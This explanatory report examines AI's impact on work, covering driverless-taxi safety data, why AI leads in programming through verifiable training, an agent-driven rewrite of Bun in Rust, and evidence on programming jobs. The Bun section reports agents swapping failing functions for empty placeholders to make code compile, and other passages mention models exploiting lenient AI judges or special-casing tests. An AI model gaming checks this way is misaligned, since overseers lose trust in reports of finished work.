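Driverless taxis provide unusually good evidence, because the companies know how far every car has travelled and crashes are hard to hide. Researchers compare the taxis' crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers in the same cities.

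Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has published the most data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common. Over about 96 million miles through June 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

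Waymo's own employees did this research, and it covers only the places and conditions where the company chooses to operate. The cars can also get guidance from remote staff. The comparison is most trustworthy for serious crashes, since people often don't report minor ones. But differences in reporting can't easily explain reductions this large.

There is still too little data to compare deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 1.15 in 96 million miles of average driving. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 32% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

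Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some had illegally passed stopped school buses. The company could send the correction to every car, but the fault had also been in every car, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one vehicle.

### How errors are caught, undone and paid for

An injury crash every million miles, a treatment failure in 2% of patients and a false citation in 6.57% of references can't be compared directly. A driver makes thousands of small decisions in a million miles, while a clinician may make only a few in a visit. Even within law, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that studies of AI measured different tasks. Waymo's figures compare AI with people, but the citation test has no human comparison, so it can't show whether AI gives false citations more often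 than lawyers do.

The professions can still be compared by what happens after an error. A software team can often undo a bad change within minutes and repeat most of its checks with little effort. In the other five kinds of work, catching an error often depends on someone reading, remembering or complaining, and a driverless car acts before anyone can review its decisions.

| Work | Unit of work | Typical check | Delay before an error shows | Can it be undone? | Who is usually liable? |
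|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A change to a program | Automatic tests and code review | Seconds to years | Usually, but not if private data has leaked | The company, within the limits of its contracts |
| Law | A brief or an answer to a legal question | The lawyer, then the other side and the judge | Days to months | Often, but fines and lost trust remain | The lawyer who signs the brief |
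| Medicine | A patient's visit | The clinician, then tests or a follow-up visit | Minutes to years | Sometimes | The clinician and the clinic |
| Accounting | A month's accounts | Comparison with outside records, then an audit | Days to years | Usually, but tax penalties may remain | The business, and sometimes its accountant |
| Customer service | A conversation | The customer's reaction | Minutes to weeks | Usually, with a correction or refund | The company |
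| Driving | A mile or a trip | The car's sensors and software | Less than a second to minutes | Not if somebody is hurt | The operator or manufacturer, depending on local law |

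## Why is AI further ahead in programming than in most other work?

AI is further ahead in programming mainly because computers can check much of the work quickly and cheaply. This helps companies train their models and helps users catch mistakes before they do damage. Programming also has many public examples and happens almost entirely in text, and AI researchers put far more effort into it than into other fields. Few other office jobs have all these advantages, so progress in programming is a poor guide to progress in office work as a whole.

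### Practice that a computer can mark

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Karpathy argues that a task suits this kind of practice if the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get a score for each one without a person's help.

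Programming often meets all three. A computer can restore a program's files in seconds, run many copies at once and test each result automatically. A lawyer, by contrast, can't argue the same case twice before the same judge.

Suppose a programmer at the online shop has already fixed the missing gift card refunds. Researchers can turn that old change into an exercise for AI, using two kinds of test that *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes:

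1. They restore the program to its state before the fix and give the model a description of the fault.
2. The model edits the code.
3. A computer runs tests for gift card refunds, which failed before the fix and should now pass. It also runs tests that passed before, in case the model has broken something else.
4. The attempt earns a reward if every test passes.

*CodeMidas* (2026) uses a training method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. In a simplified version, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removed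 tasks that an existing model already solved reliably.

Public code can be turned into a huge number of these exercises. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University automatically built 807,693 of them from GitHub pull requests. Many projects have too few tests for this, so *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* used an agent to write the missing ones.

Software also lets researchers go back to the middle of an attempt. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes restoring a program to its state at a particular step, trying a different action and continuing to the final tests. This helps show which step made the difference without anyone having to judge each one. The method improved results on three programming benchmarks.

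In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved them. But Wei also observes that benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular. There are therefore few to show whether AI would have improved more slowly on such tasks.

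A broader comparison of occupations suggests that suitability for training only partly explains AI's lead in programming. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had an AI model assess 17,951 tasks from O*NET. The 43.9% of tasks that need a human body scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight characteristics, such as how someone could verify the result, how easily a computer could simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. The researchers then converted each task's average rating to a scale from 0 to 100.

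Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average, at 56.1, but office and administrative support was close behind at 53.2, followed by business and finance at 50.4. The highest-scoring individual occupations were mostly clerical, such as data entry keyers at 76 and payroll clerks at 75. If suitability for training were the whole explanation, AI companies should have made at least as much progress with payroll as with programming.

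The scores estimate what AI could learn if it were trained. Building training exercises costs money, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that companies have less reason to spend it on some high-scoring jobs because the pay is low. The scores are also ratings generated by AI models. Three models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, but nobody has checked the ranking against the results of training.

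### How AI agents rewrote Bun

Easy checking helps just as much after training, when agents do real work. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Mistakes in managing memory had caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, rejects many such mistakes.

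In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite. He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked at once, some writing code and others looking for reasons it was wrong.

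The compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the first complete version, which the agents used as a to-do list. They then worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. After 11 days the new version passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the translation would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

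This was an unusually favourable task, because the old version of Bun already determined what the new one should do. Its tests, which made more than a million checks, were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could also run on the Rust version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* argues that a similar project would need an extremely thorough set of tests, a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work.

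Even with these advantages, the agents needed supervision. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced some functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They stopped doing this after he changed the instructions.

The finished translation also introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed. In one, the agents had copied a necessary step into a type of check that Rust leaves out of release versions. The step ran during development but not in the released program, so web pages sometimes didn't update when a developer changed their code. Sumner's team has fixed all 19.

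In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, reasonably asks why tests that missed so many bugs in Bun's old code would be good enough for a million new lines. Kelley implies that a program can pass every test and still have serious faults. But Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which can find memory errors that tests miss, and on reviewing agents, which caught others.

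The new version has worked well enough for wide use. Claude Code has run on it since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an established tool, and its team reports that the first stable release in Rust passes 1,517 more of the Node.js tests than version 1.3 did. Part of that improvement probably comes from work done after the translation.

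Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who argues that AI can produce very complex software if someone builds a way to verify it and gives proper direction. Some people were less impressed because the agents could compare their work with an existing program, but Dix thinks this undersells the achievement. The Bun project supports his argument, though building the checks may be most of the work, and nobody has a comparable set of a million checks for a new legal strategy or a hospital reorganisation.

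### Do tests check the right thing?

Tests can show that code does what somebody asked for, but not that they asked for the right thing. Timbs argues in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain* that the hardest part of software engineering is "deciding what code should exist". If a manager asks for a way to save work, then before tests can check the code, an engineer has to decide what it should do when the user is offline or when two people change the same document.

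Timbs draws on a 1985 essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the problem. Code is an incomplete record of that understanding. An agent rewarded only for passing tests might add a special rule for one customer's account instead of finding out why the account causes an error.

The tests used in AI training also have more ordinary faults. *CodeMidas* cites research showing that SWE-bench tests accepted some incorrect fixes, and other work describing tests so strict that they can reject valid ones. The Beam team used an AI judge to check whether its tests enforced the requested behaviour. Better tests make the reward match the request more closely, but they can't show whether the request was sensible.

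Timbs is right that this limits how much of a software engineer's job AI can learn from tests. But the explanation for AI's lead still holds, because other professions have the same problem. A lawyer also has to find out what a client really needs from a contract. Once someone has decided what a program should do, a computer can check much of the result within minutes, whereas there is no similar test of whether a contract will hold up in a dispute.

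The objection is stronger against the claim that programming is the easiest job for AI. Timbs thinks data entry, administrative work and large parts of accounting may be easier to automate, because institutions have already settled most of the rules. That fits the high scores Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found for clerical work.

### Other advantages of programming

Griffith emphasises how much of their professional work programmers have made public. GitHub holds billions of lines of code and records of how people changed it, and programmers have answered millions of one another's questions on Stack Overflow. Doctors can't publish their patients' records in the same way, and architecture firms seldom publish their complete design files.

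Programming also takes place almost entirely in text, which language models already read and write. This helps explain why AI is better at code and reports than at the 3D models and animations in the Remote Labor Index. It doesn't explain why AI is better at programming than at law, which is also mostly text and has millions of published court decisions. Griffith thinks legal research mainly lacks quick feedback. Large amounts of public text therefore help, but don't seem to be enough.

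Programmers spent decades building tests and other tools to catch their own mistakes, and AI agents can now use the same tools. The people who develop AI are usually programmers too. They can judge whether a model's code is good, and they benefit immediately when it improves. Anthropic's rewrite of Bun, for example, improved a program that its own coding agent depends on. It is hard to know how much this matters, because we can't observe how AI would have developed if people in another profession had built it.

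Law is a smaller barrier in software than in medicine or driving. In most countries anyone can write and sell ordinary software without a licence, so companies could try coding agents as soon as they became available. Software for aircraft and medical devices is an exception. Lower legal barriers can help explain why programmers adopted AI quickly, but not why models do well on programming tests.

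Researchers have also put much more effort into programming than into most other work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to types of work. The tasks were overwhelmingly concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6% of American employment.

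| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Physical work can't explain this neglect, since most work in all three fields is digital. Wang and colleagues think researchers favour programming because its tasks are easy to describe and its results are easy to verify. This focus can also add to programming's lead, because good benchmarks help developers see which changes improve their models.

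Counting benchmark examples only roughly measures effort, since AI companies don't publish most of their training tasks. Better programming can also help with other jobs, for instance when an agent writes a short program to clean up a spreadsheet. And because other fields lack tests, AI could improve at management or law without researchers being able to measure it well.

### How checking affects the cost of using AI

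Cheap checking can make AI worth using even when it often fails. Suppose a person tries AI first, checks the result, and does the work by hand if the check finds an error. The expected cost is:

drafting + checking + (1 − *p*)·*d*·*h* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)·*L*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI's draft is right, *d* is the chance that the check catches an error, *h* is the cost of doing the work by hand, and *L* is the loss from an error that the check misses. The third part of the formula is the average cost of redoing work after a caught error, and the last part is the average loss from missed errors.

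The figures in this example are invented. A software task and a legal filing each cost 100 to do by hand. The AI gets the software task right 70% of the time and the legal filing right 80% of the time, and the check catches 90% of errors in both. A missed error costs 200 in software and 3,000 in law.

| | Software task | Legal filing |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting with AI | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 15 | 60 |
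| Redoing work after a caught error | 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 |
| Loss from missed errors | 0.3 × 0.1 × 200 = 6 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 60 |
| **Total expected cost** | **53** | **143** |

AI saves 47 on the software task but adds 43 to the cost of the legal filing, even though it is right more often in law. With these figures, AI would be worth using if it were right more than about 27% of the time on the software task and more than about 91% of the time on the legal filing.

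Cheaper checking could also change the result, even if the model were no more accurate. If checking the legal filing cost 15 instead of 60, the total would fall to 98, making AI slightly cheaper than working by hand.

The comparison is also unfair to AI if it assumes that people never make mistakes. If a lawyer working alone makes an error that costs 3,000 in more than about 1.4% of filings, the average cost of working by hand rises above 143, and AI becomes cheaper. An employer needs to know how often its staff make serious mistakes, as well as how often AI does.

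### Does success in programming mean that other office work is next?

Extending the argument from programming to all other office work requires several further assumptions. What AI learns from programming would have to help with other tasks, or companies would have to train it on those tasks directly. People would need an affordable way to check the results, and employers would have to be willing and legally able to use them. These assumptions are plausible for much routine computer work, but far less plausible for work whose results are judged subjectively or where mistakes are rare but expensive.

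Rising scores on GDPval are good evidence that AI is improving outside programming. But they don't show that programming skill carried over to other work, since AI companies may have trained newer models on more office tasks. Karpathy thinks that without a way to verify results, progress depends on weaker methods, such as imitating people, or on skills learned elsewhere, which may not transfer.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) examine this question in *Data-Driven Automation* with an economic model in which data from one task can help automate others. They find that even where automation eventually reaches every task, the last part is slow, because the share of work that people do falls as a power law, declining more and more slowly. For example, if people still did 40% of tasks after ten years, they might do 20% after 20 years and 10% after 40. The result is theoretical, so it can't show which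 jobs will change first or how long the process will take.

Companies are already trying to give AI ways to practise other office work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe startups that build simulated workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat program and a web browser, where AI can practise an entire job. Meta has begun recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train agents. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 programming exercises built for AI, as well as an exercise in making slides, with automatic checks of the layout.

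Other office work is harder to check than code. A program can detect text running off a slide, but not whether the presentation will persuade its audience. The economist Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that AI will solve part of this problem by checking documents for factual accuracy and logical consistency. That would make more kinds of work suitable for training AI and lower the cost of using it. AI judges can be much too generous, though, as one was on the Remote Labor Index. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn to exploit its mistakes.

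"Office work" is also too broad a category for this prediction. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that chief executives scored below the median occupation for suitability for AI training, partly because people disagree about what counts as success and a computer can't easily simulate the job. Air traffic controllers and power plant operators scored above the median because instruments give quick feedback and the results are clear. The law may still require a person in the control room, but for training AI, these jobs are more like programming than an executive's job is.

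## Is AI reducing the number of programming jobs?

AI has probably slowed the growth of programming jobs in the United States, but the number of software engineers was still rising in mid-2026. Companies seem to be hiring fewer beginners, while experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. Interest rates, tax law and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also affected software companies, so nobody knows how much of the slowdown AI caused. AI's future effect on jobs depends on how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper, and on how much of the work still needs an engineer.

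### Employment and job postings

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of jobs to grow for software developers and shrink for computer programmers. In 2024 the United States had about 1.9 million jobs for software developers and testers, and about 121,000 for programmers. In 2025 the bureau projected that by 2034 the first group would grow by 15%, or roughly 280,000 jobs, and the second would shrink by 6%, or about 7,000 jobs. A headline about disappearing programmer jobs can therefore be accurate but apply to only about 6% of the jobs in the two groups combined.

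Programmer employment was already shrinking before AI could write much code. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think AI is speeding up an old trend that makes purely technical skill less valuable. Some of the decline may also come from companies changing employees' titles from programmer to developer. The official projections predate the coding agents of 2026, so they are of little use for judging how those agents affect jobs.

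More recent estimates by Federal Reserve economists, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, suggest that since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If it would otherwise have grown by 4% a year but grew by 1% instead, after three years there would be 3% more jobs than at the start, but about 8% fewer than there would have been without AI. People who disagree about whether AI has reduced programming jobs could therefore both be right, if one compares today's number with the number in 2022 and the other compares it with the number there would have been without AI.

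The Federal Reserve estimate leaves out self-employment, so some of the missing engineers may be running their own businesses. It also depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

Job postings respond faster than employment. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports figures from the job site Indeed, first published by CNBC. Software postings in the United States peaked in 2022 and then fell steeply. Between late February 2025 and October 2026 they rose by almost 15%, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. They had therefore been about 37% below it in February 2025, and the recovery has closed roughly a quarter of that gap.

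The recovery has favoured experienced people. Senior positions accounted for 71% of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title, some of which were also senior, accounted for 37%.

Rachitsky (2026) is less optimistic, reporting in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers has stalled. Rachitsky's data cover openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, whereas Indeed's cover American employers of every kind. Most software engineers work outside the software industry, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, so both sets of data could be right if banks, hospitals and manufacturers are now doing more of the hiring.

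### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence about beginners comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from ADP, which processes pay for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The study followed firms that were in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure score and compared employment with its level in November 2022.

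Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers that each set of jobs had at the start, the more exposed jobs later had about 89 and the less exposed ones about 110. The first figure is 19% lower than the second, which is the gap the researchers report. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

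Older workers in exposed jobs did much better, with employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups growing by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group, so the data show no general loss of jobs to AI.

Programming follows the same pattern. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, as reported by Tech Times UK. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap for young workers when they left out all computer occupations, so the problem isn't limited to programming.

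### Slower hiring, not more dismissals

Employment can fall because companies hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, at least as much so in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Hiring slowed almost everywhere, but more for young people in exposed jobs.

When a company hires fewer people, its number of young workers can fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose a company hires 25 people aged 22 every year and they all stay. It will have 100 employees aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, four years later it will have 80 employees in that age range, because the larger groups it hired earlier will all be 26 or older.

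Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) also found that fewer people were entering junior roles because of "slower hiring rather than increased separations". Hyman and colleagues (2026), however, found signs of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe that evidence as only suggestive.

Beginners may be easier to replace because they know mostly what courses and textbooks teach, and language models have learned from the same material. Experienced engineers also have tacit knowledge, such as why their company's online shop handles gift cards in a strange way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth for beginners in occupations that rely on formal, documented knowledge, and faster growth for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice.

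The study also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude, with no similar fall where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why the effects of a general hiring slump would depend on how people use a chatbot.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Among workers who stayed in their jobs, base pay grew slightly more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, at all ages. For a while, young software developers' average pay rose somewhat faster than older developers'. Employers may have valued young developers more, or they may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would also raise the average. The records omit bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's income.

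### How strong the payroll evidence is

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. One reason is that exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may have had other problems, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. When they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and was only weakly statistically significant.

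Neither figure is clearly the right one. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, but not adjusting for it exaggerates AI's effect if graduates were struggling for unrelated reasons.

A more serious concern is that the pattern is much weaker in government survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, where the confidence interval included zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the difference between the two sources comes mostly from education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's weights explain part of it.

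Timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. Young workers in exposed jobs began to fall behind soon after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised around it. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, compares exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm and finds a clear decline only from 2024, so the earlier fall probably had other causes, at least in part. The results of these comparisons have since become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up.

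### Interest rates, taxes and pandemic hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay engineers now for a product that may earn money in five years. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs, such as construction. Adjusting for this barely changed the gap for young workers (from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points), and it kept widening after rates peaked.

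This test is less decisive for software than it seems, because it relies on the effects of rate changes before 2020, which mostly reached the economy through industries that produce goods. Start-ups that depend on investors may have reacted quite differently in 2022.

A change in American tax law also took effect in 2022, after which companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. A company with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' salaries could therefore owe tax despite making no profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025.

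The tax change can't explain why employment also weakened for young people outside software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology firms and when they excluded computer occupations. But a test that leaves out programmers can't show how much the tax change reduced hiring of programmers.

Over-hiring in the pandemic is the third common explanation. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 or so took them below where they had started, so the end of the boom is a poor explanation for most of the later decline.

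For software in particular, over-hiring is a better explanation. Software job postings peaked in 2022, so the correction was just beginning when ChatGPT appeared. Any hiring slump also hurts young people most, because they are the ones looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the steep fall in employment for young developers "is a consequence of various factors".

Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with payroll data, the link with AI remained. The two groups may disagree because they define junior workers differently, one by role and the other by age.

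Interest rates, taxes and the end of the pandemic boom together explain well why software hiring fell in 2022 and 2023. They are much less convincing for 2025 and 2026, when software job postings were recovering but beginners in jobs exposed to AI were still falling further behind. AI is a more plausible cause of that gap, though the data can't show how much of the gap it caused.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

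Several companies cut thousands of jobs in 2026 amid talk of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three prominent cases and found other explanations for each.

Block, the payments company behind Cash App, announced 4,000 job cuts in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made it possible to work in smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who refused a large pay rise and left, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

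Snap, which owns Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it wrote 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. The cuts included 150 jobs of many kinds in its augmented reality division. If AI had been the main cause, the cuts would more likely have targeted programming jobs across the company.

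Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May while making deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". He said the company was removing management layers and jobs that mainly involved coordination.

The companies in these cases had other reasons to cut jobs, but AI may still have played a part. A company that needs to save money may be more willing to try working with fewer engineers if it thinks agents can do the remaining work. Still, a chief executive's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

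Some companies also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had done so because of AI they were already using. Workers cut in anticipation of AI still lost their jobs because of it, even if it couldn't yet do their work. But their companies may have to hire again if those expectations are wrong.

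Since March 2025, New York has required companies that report large layoffs or closures to the state to say whether AI or automation was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none cited either. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 workers, or 0.2%.

This is strong evidence that companies in New York are not openly replacing large numbers of people with AI. It is weaker evidence about how many people AI has actually replaced, because employers fill in the form themselves. A company may want to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, but prefer not to tell a state government that AI replaced its workers.

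The form also can't record jobs that a company never advertised. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that dismissing engineers is expensive and loses the tacit knowledge that helps a company use AI well. A company can instead shrink by not replacing engineers who leave. If 10% leave each year, it will have 27% fewer engineers after three years without issuing a layoff notice.

AI also eliminates some jobs indirectly, by reducing demand for what a company sells rather than by doing its employees' work. Chegg, which helps students with homework, and Stack Overflow, which answers programmers' questions, both laid off staff after people began asking chatbots instead.

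### Freelance work

Freelance markets may show the effects of AI sooner than ordinary employment, because a client who no longer needs help can stop posting projects. In November 2026, OpenAI and the freelance website Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a report on how demand is changing. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, because OpenAI sells AI tools and Upwork needs freelancers and clients to believe there will still be work for people.

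MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) found that AI-related freelance projects were larger than others. Fixed-price projects that mentioned AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same field and month. Freelancers on hourly AI contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but clients offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher.

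These figures describe only the projects that clients still post, so they can't show whether freelancers have more work in total. Clients may ask for AI mainly when they already have a large project. Or they may now do the small projects themselves, which would raise the average size of the projects they post even if no project grew. OpenAI and Upwork do not claim that AI caused the differences.

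Other sources suggest that small jobs are disappearing. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives counts from the data company Vollna. In 2025, the number of projects on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 categories, including a 27% fall in IT and networking, which is related to programming but isn't the same thing. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers also told investors that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less.

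Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. In those categories, freelancers' education, experience and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to care somewhat less about who does the work when AI can help almost anyone do it passably.

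Coding may be an exception for people with enough experience. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported that demand for repetitive coding had dipped but clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects. Freelancers who spent at least a quarter of their time coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Those figures also come from Upwork, and inflation could account for much of the increase.

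Upwork's financial forecasts deserve more weight than its research, because the company has no reason to make its prospects look worse than they are. In 2026 it cut its revenue forecast for the year from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. The new forecast assumes more AI-related automation and no improvement in the job market, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. But Upwork is also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search results.

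### What happens when software gets cheaper

AI that makes engineers more productive can raise or lower the number of engineers. Each program takes less work, but programs also get cheaper, so people buy more of them. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that in other occupations too, lower costs can increase demand enough for employment to grow.

A simple formula shows which effect is larger. Suppose each engineer can produce *A* times as much software as before, and the price falls to 1/*A* of what it was. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If *e* is 2, a 1% fall in price increases the amount people buy by about 2%.

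1. The lower price multiplies the amount of software people buy by *A*^*e*.
2. Each engineer produces *A* times as much, so the number of engineers needed is *A*^*e* divided by *A*.
3. Employment is therefore multiplied by *A*^(*e* − 1).

With *A* = 1.3, each engineer produces 30% more and the price falls by about 23%. If *e* is 1.5, people buy about 48% more software, so companies need about 14% more engineers (1.48 ÷ 1.3). If *e* is 0.5, people buy only about 14% more software, so companies need about 12% fewer engineers.

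| Output per engineer | Change in employment if *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | −12% | 0% | +14% |
| 2 times as much | −29% | 0% | +41% |
| 5 times as much | −55% | 0% | +124% |

Whether employment rises or falls depends only on whether *e* is above or below 1. Better AI makes the change larger but does not reverse it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic, meaning that people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper. Programming employment in the United States grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions of jobs, even as programmers became far more productive. Demand has grown so much that a modern car runs on something like a hundred million lines of code. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can eat only so much more when food gets cheaper.

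This history is encouraging, but it doesn't measure *e*. Cheaper computers, rising incomes and new uses created by the internet would have increased demand for software even if the cost of writing a program had stayed the same.

The right value of *A* is also uncertain. It should measure the gain in finished software, which is much smaller than the gain in code. If that gain is about 7%, as in the earlier example of faster coding at a firm, employment would change by only about 3% in either direction. So it is unsurprising that Chen and Stratton detected no change in employment at firms that adopted agents, though they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

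### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that companies pass all of their cost savings on to customers. If a company keeps part of the saving as profit, the price falls less and demand grows less. Suppose output per engineer rises by 30% but the price falls by only 12%. With *e* = 1.5, customers buy about 21% more software. Because each engineer can produce 30% more, employment falls by about 7% instead of rising by 14%.

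It also treats all engineers as interchangeable. Total employment could rise by 14% while companies hire hardly any beginners and add senior engineers to supervise agents. The value of *e* could also change. For example, a hospital may be eager to buy its first scheduling program but won't want a tenth, however low the price.

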